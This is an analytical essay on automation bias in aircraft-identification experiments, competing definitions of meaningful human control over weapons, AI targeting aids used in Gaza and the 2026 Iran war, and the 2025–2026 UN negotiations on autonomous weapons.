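Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft under time limits of seven or ten seconds. In the last five, which were harder, the picture could completely hide one of the three features.

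In most rounds, participants then received a second opinion from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether this advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. In the remaining rounds, participants got no advice and no chance to revise their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little background in AI and levelled off among those with the most. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

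In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They recorded automation bias when a participant switched to the AI's wrong answer in one of the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check that answer.

| Result in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public | Share of what |
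|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | Apparently all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| The same, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% | Rounds in which the AI was wrong |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | Apparently all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

The adjusted figures better measure how often people accept a wrong recommendation. They are about twice as high mainly because they leave out the rounds in which the AI was right. They also account for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. The cadets' figure is imprecise, but its 95% confidence interval (4.4% to 12.1%) does not overlap with the public's (15.0% to 21.3%).

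Kahn and colleagues label the last row of the table "algorithm aversion" and conclude that cadets were no more willing than the public to take good advice, but the measure is too loose to support this. Since the AI was right in about half of the rounds, the 229 cases in that row would be nearly 90% of the cadets' rounds with correct advice. Cadets who got 77% of the practice rounds right cannot have disagreed with correct advice that often. The count probably includes many cases in which cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

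The experiment also casts some doubt on whether the bias has much to do with automation. Across all rounds, cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was also small in the matched public sample, at 12.1% and 11.1%. The description of the adviser did affect the cadets, who switched 8.5% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. Relying more on tested systems would be sensible with real equipment, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

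### Limits of the West Point result

Skill may account for part of the cadets' advantage. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely above the 50% expected from chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjusted comparison accounts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The two samples were collected three years apart. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of AI, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. The first point is true, but the experiment measured how people respond to an AI's advice, which their experience of AI could affect. A new public sample from 2025 would have removed this doubt. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot prove that military training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and fewer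 than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

The design could not detect errors of omission because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. This is a serious gap because training in Skitka's experiment reduced errors of commission but left errors of omission unchanged.

The experiment imposed time pressure, but none of the fear, fatigue or confusion of combat. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. A Patriot crew sees the computer's classification first, and may never form a separate judgement to compare it with.

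### Illustration: 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. The number of wrong recommendations that get past the operator depends on how often the operator accepts them. These totals are invented, but the acceptance rates come from the experiments.

| Wrong recommendations accepted | Where the rate comes from | Wrong ones that pass | Wrong ones stopped |
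|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Students in the 1999 flight simulation | About 33 | About 17 |
| 18% | Young, university-educated public | 9 | 41 |
| 8% | West Point cadets | 4 | 46 |

The 65% comes from a different task, so the gap between the first row and the others does not measure a difference between groups of people. Some of the gap may arise because the students saw the computer's instruction before making their own decision.

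Greater reliability can be worth having even if it makes people less careful. If engineers cut the errors from 50 to 10 and operators accepted 65% of the remaining errors, six or seven would get through, fewer than the nine that get through when operators accept 18% of 50. The table also leaves out the 950 correct recommendations. An operator who wrongly rejected 1% of those would make nine or ten more mistakes, more than twice the number of errors that get through at the cadets' rate.

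## Whether human control over weapons can be meaningful

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The UK government had promised that people would always control its weapons, and the group wanted the government to explain what that control would consist of. Later definitions differ mainly in how much they require of the person who approves an attack and of those who made earlier decisions.

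In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three components of such control, two concerning the operator's decision and one concerning preparation. In a 2016 briefing for UN delegates, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes did not count it as meaningful control when someone presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, put the most weight in its 2021 position on limits that commanders and designers fix in advance.

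| Definition | At the time of the attack | Beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Formal approval | Someone authorises the shot | Nothing |
| Article 36 | Someone who knows why the system suggested the target takes a positive action to start the attack | Planners have adequate information about the target area and the weapon's effects |
| Horowitz and Scharre | The operator decides consciously and knows enough to judge whether the attack is lawful | Designers test the weapon, and the military trains its operators |
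| Roff and Moyes | People can judge and intervene in time | The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent |
| ICRC | People can supervise the weapon and switch it off | Limits on the type of target, area, duration and scale of use |

Only the approach in the first row relies entirely on last-moment approval, and none of these authors defends it. Military practice has sometimes come close to it. For example, Patriot crews met the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" by being present at the controls.

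### The argument that control is an illusion

The case against relying on human approval has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Under time pressure, operators tend to accept what the machine proposes.
2. Accepting a proposal without judging it is not control.
3. A rule that someone must approve each attack therefore does not secure control.

The conclusion is modest, since human approval could stop many errors without guaranteeing control. In the experiments, people accepted between 8% and 65% of wrong recommendations, depending on who they were and what the task was. Showing that control is an illusion would require evidence that operators accept nearly everything, whatever their training, equipment and time. The second premise also needs a qualification. A crew may accept a recommendation quickly because it has already judged, on good evidence, that the system is reliable in those conditions.

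Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts made the argument from history in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence systems. They argue that decades of automation have left operators with a job that is both minimal and impossibly complex. Operators mostly watch, then have seconds to judge the output of a system they may not fully understand. Governments treat these systems as acceptable, so Bode and Watts think their use has already lowered the standard of human control, with little public debate. This complicates the approach of Horowitz and Scharre, who look to existing weapons for a sense of what control normally involves.

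Patriot's history supports much of this account. But the US military raised the standard again after the 2003 shootdowns, when the Army added a control that requires explicit consent to each engagement. Air defence is also a hard case because the enemy sets the pace. An attacker who chooses when to strike can usually give people more time to think.

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings goes further than Bode and Watts and calls meaningful human control "illusory" and possibly a red herring. If it means that a person launches the weapon, she writes, that person may be 4,000 miles from the target. Control could also mean watching the weapon until impact and aborting when something looks wrong, but the person doing this would have too much information and too little time. Even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react.

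Cummings's two main examples extend the argument beyond automation bias. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the F-15 pilots did not know. In 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. In her account, nobody in either case deferred to a computer's recommendation. She is criticising human judgement under pressure, with or without a machine's advice, so displaying that advice better would answer only part of her criticism.

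The embassy bombing fits Cummings's conclusion poorly. She thinks the most meaningful control lies in deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions, but the Belgrade mission went wrong at that stage, when the planners were not making a split-second decision. A more accurate weapon would still have hit the embassy. She answers that the line of accountability for such mistakes is clear, which helps to assign blame afterwards but does not prevent the error.

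### Certifying weapons before use

Cummings wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. In the strategic layer, a senior decision maker certifies that a target is legitimate and states the conditions under which it remains so. This person has to apply the legal principles of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids excessive harm to them.

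At the design layer, the weapon's manufacturer and the military that buys it would have to prove, through rigorous testing, that it identifies targets, responds to unexpected events and follows the rules of engagement significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. They would also have to show that it resists hacking. Cummings wants international standards for these tests and wants the United States to stop shielding weapons manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

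According to Cummings, the Tomahawk already passes the test when the target is a fixed, well-mapped building, because it matches the scene below to stored maps without using machine learning. Systems that rely on machine learning to recognise moving targets did not pass it in 2019. She shows an image classifier misidentifying a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck in unusual positions, which are common on a battlefield. She therefore thought that people still had to find such targets themselves, which is hard to reconcile with calling their control illusory. If a weapon did pass, she argues, militaries would be obliged to use it.

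At a leading AI conference in December 2025, Cummings argued that governments should prohibit the use of generative AI to control or guide any weapon, because language models make too many mistakes. This is stricter than her 2019 position but consistent with it, since a system that unreliable could not be certified.

The main difficulty is testing. Cummings admits that engineers do not know how to predict when a vision system will misidentify something, especially in unforeseen conditions. A weapon can also perform well on average and still be dangerous when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, as they did over Iraq in 2003. Finally, tests are useful only if the military acts on bad results, and the Army relied on Patriot's automatic mode despite the misclassifications in its pre-war tests.

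### Control exercised earlier

Much of what Cummings proposes is human control, since people choose the targets, set the conditions and decide whether the weapon is good enough. Roff and Moyes also want control to begin before the attack, and the ICRC's limits on area and duration have the same purpose. The disagreement is over whether these early decisions are enough if no one can step in later.

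Limits set early can prevent some errors that a vigilant operator cannot. Narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles might have kept Patriot from misclassifying the British Tornado, however much the Patriot crew trusted the system. They probably would not have saved the Navy F/A-18, because the false track in that case looked like a ballistic missile.

One reply to the illusion argument is that better training and interfaces could weaken its first premise. The West Point result and Skitka's training experiment give this reply some support, but training cannot help much when an operator has no time to apply it.

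The ICRC accepts that people could not control some weapons however well they were trained, and it would prohibit those weapons. Its proposed ban covers autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and those that target people. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because biased software could be especially lethal to groups that already face discrimination.

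Stop Killer Robots calls automation bias a threat to meaningful human control and therefore a reason for strict rules. Cummings cites much the same human weaknesses but concludes that machines should take over wherever they prove more accurate. Both sides accept that people make poor last-second supervisors, so more evidence of human error will not settle the dispute. They disagree about whether anyone can measure a weapon's reliability in the conditions where it will be used. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting software choose which people to kill, and a perfect score in Cummings's tests would not remove that objection.

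### Targeting aids in Gaza and Iran

The programs that militaries have used to suggest targets in recent wars are decision support systems, because a person still authorises each strike. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not cover them, but the argument that human control is an illusion applies to them directly.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that a sample check had found it about 90% accurate. One described spending 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 90% figure held for everyone marked, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly, and confirming their sex would have caught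 very few of the errors involving men.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts could be partly compatible if the 20 seconds came at the end of a longer process, but the officers said they had no duty to check why the program had chosen someone. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the military's records.

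If the officers are right, this is a clearer case of approval without judgement than either Patriot shootdown, but a less clear case of automation bias. The officers said their superiors had told them to treat the program's output almost as an order, so the deference was a policy and not just a habit of mind. The short reviews were also a choice. A Patriot crew has only seconds because a missile may be coming, whereas commanders working through a list of suspects at home can allow an hour for each.

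The 2026 war with Iran raised the same worry on a larger scale. The Washington Post reported in March that US forces had struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used Maven, a targeting platform that incorporated Anthropic's Claude, to suggest hundreds of targets and rank them by importance. The strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds, but that average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared much of the list before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said that people always made the final decision, but this does not establish how closely they examined each target.

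A strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war killed well over 100 people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had traced the mistake to outdated intelligence that still showed the site as part of a neighbouring naval base. If so, the failure resembles the Belgrade bombing more than the Patriot cases. Old data can mislead a planner as easily as a program, but a faster process gives people fewer chances to notice the error.

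### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on draft terms for a possible agreement.

The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This looks like a compromise between the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", and Pentagon policy, which since 2012 has asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment". It leaves the hardest question open, since two states could disagree completely about what a given context requires.

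The wording then changed. During the group's last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged negotiators to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The experts adopted their report on 4 September. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it a week later and spoke of "control and human judgment", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). If the report uses the same word order, a government could argue that only the judgement has to be human.

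The draft also referred to preventing and mitigating bias, and Human Rights Watch wanted to keep those passages. Stop Killer Robots had asked for the more exact term "algorithmic bias", meaning bias in the software, and treated automation bias as a separate danger. The distinction matters because better data may reduce algorithmic bias but make automation bias worse.

In den Bosch called the agreed text "a monumental result", but Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia told the same meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes. Under that position, a government could count a 20-second approval as human control. Russia also saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

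The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Delegates recalled that deadline, according to the UN disarmament office's summary, *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was the last realistic chance to meet it. Nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on binding rules, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

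Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. He favours a treaty, and his account is partisan but detailed. At about two in the morning, the text would still have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

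Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, announced that all 128 states taking part would begin to draft an instrument over the next two years. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that the decision left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, and attributed this weaker result to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument.

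The drafting will also proceed by consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block binding rules. Løvold concludes that states wanting such rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did so and got their treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.
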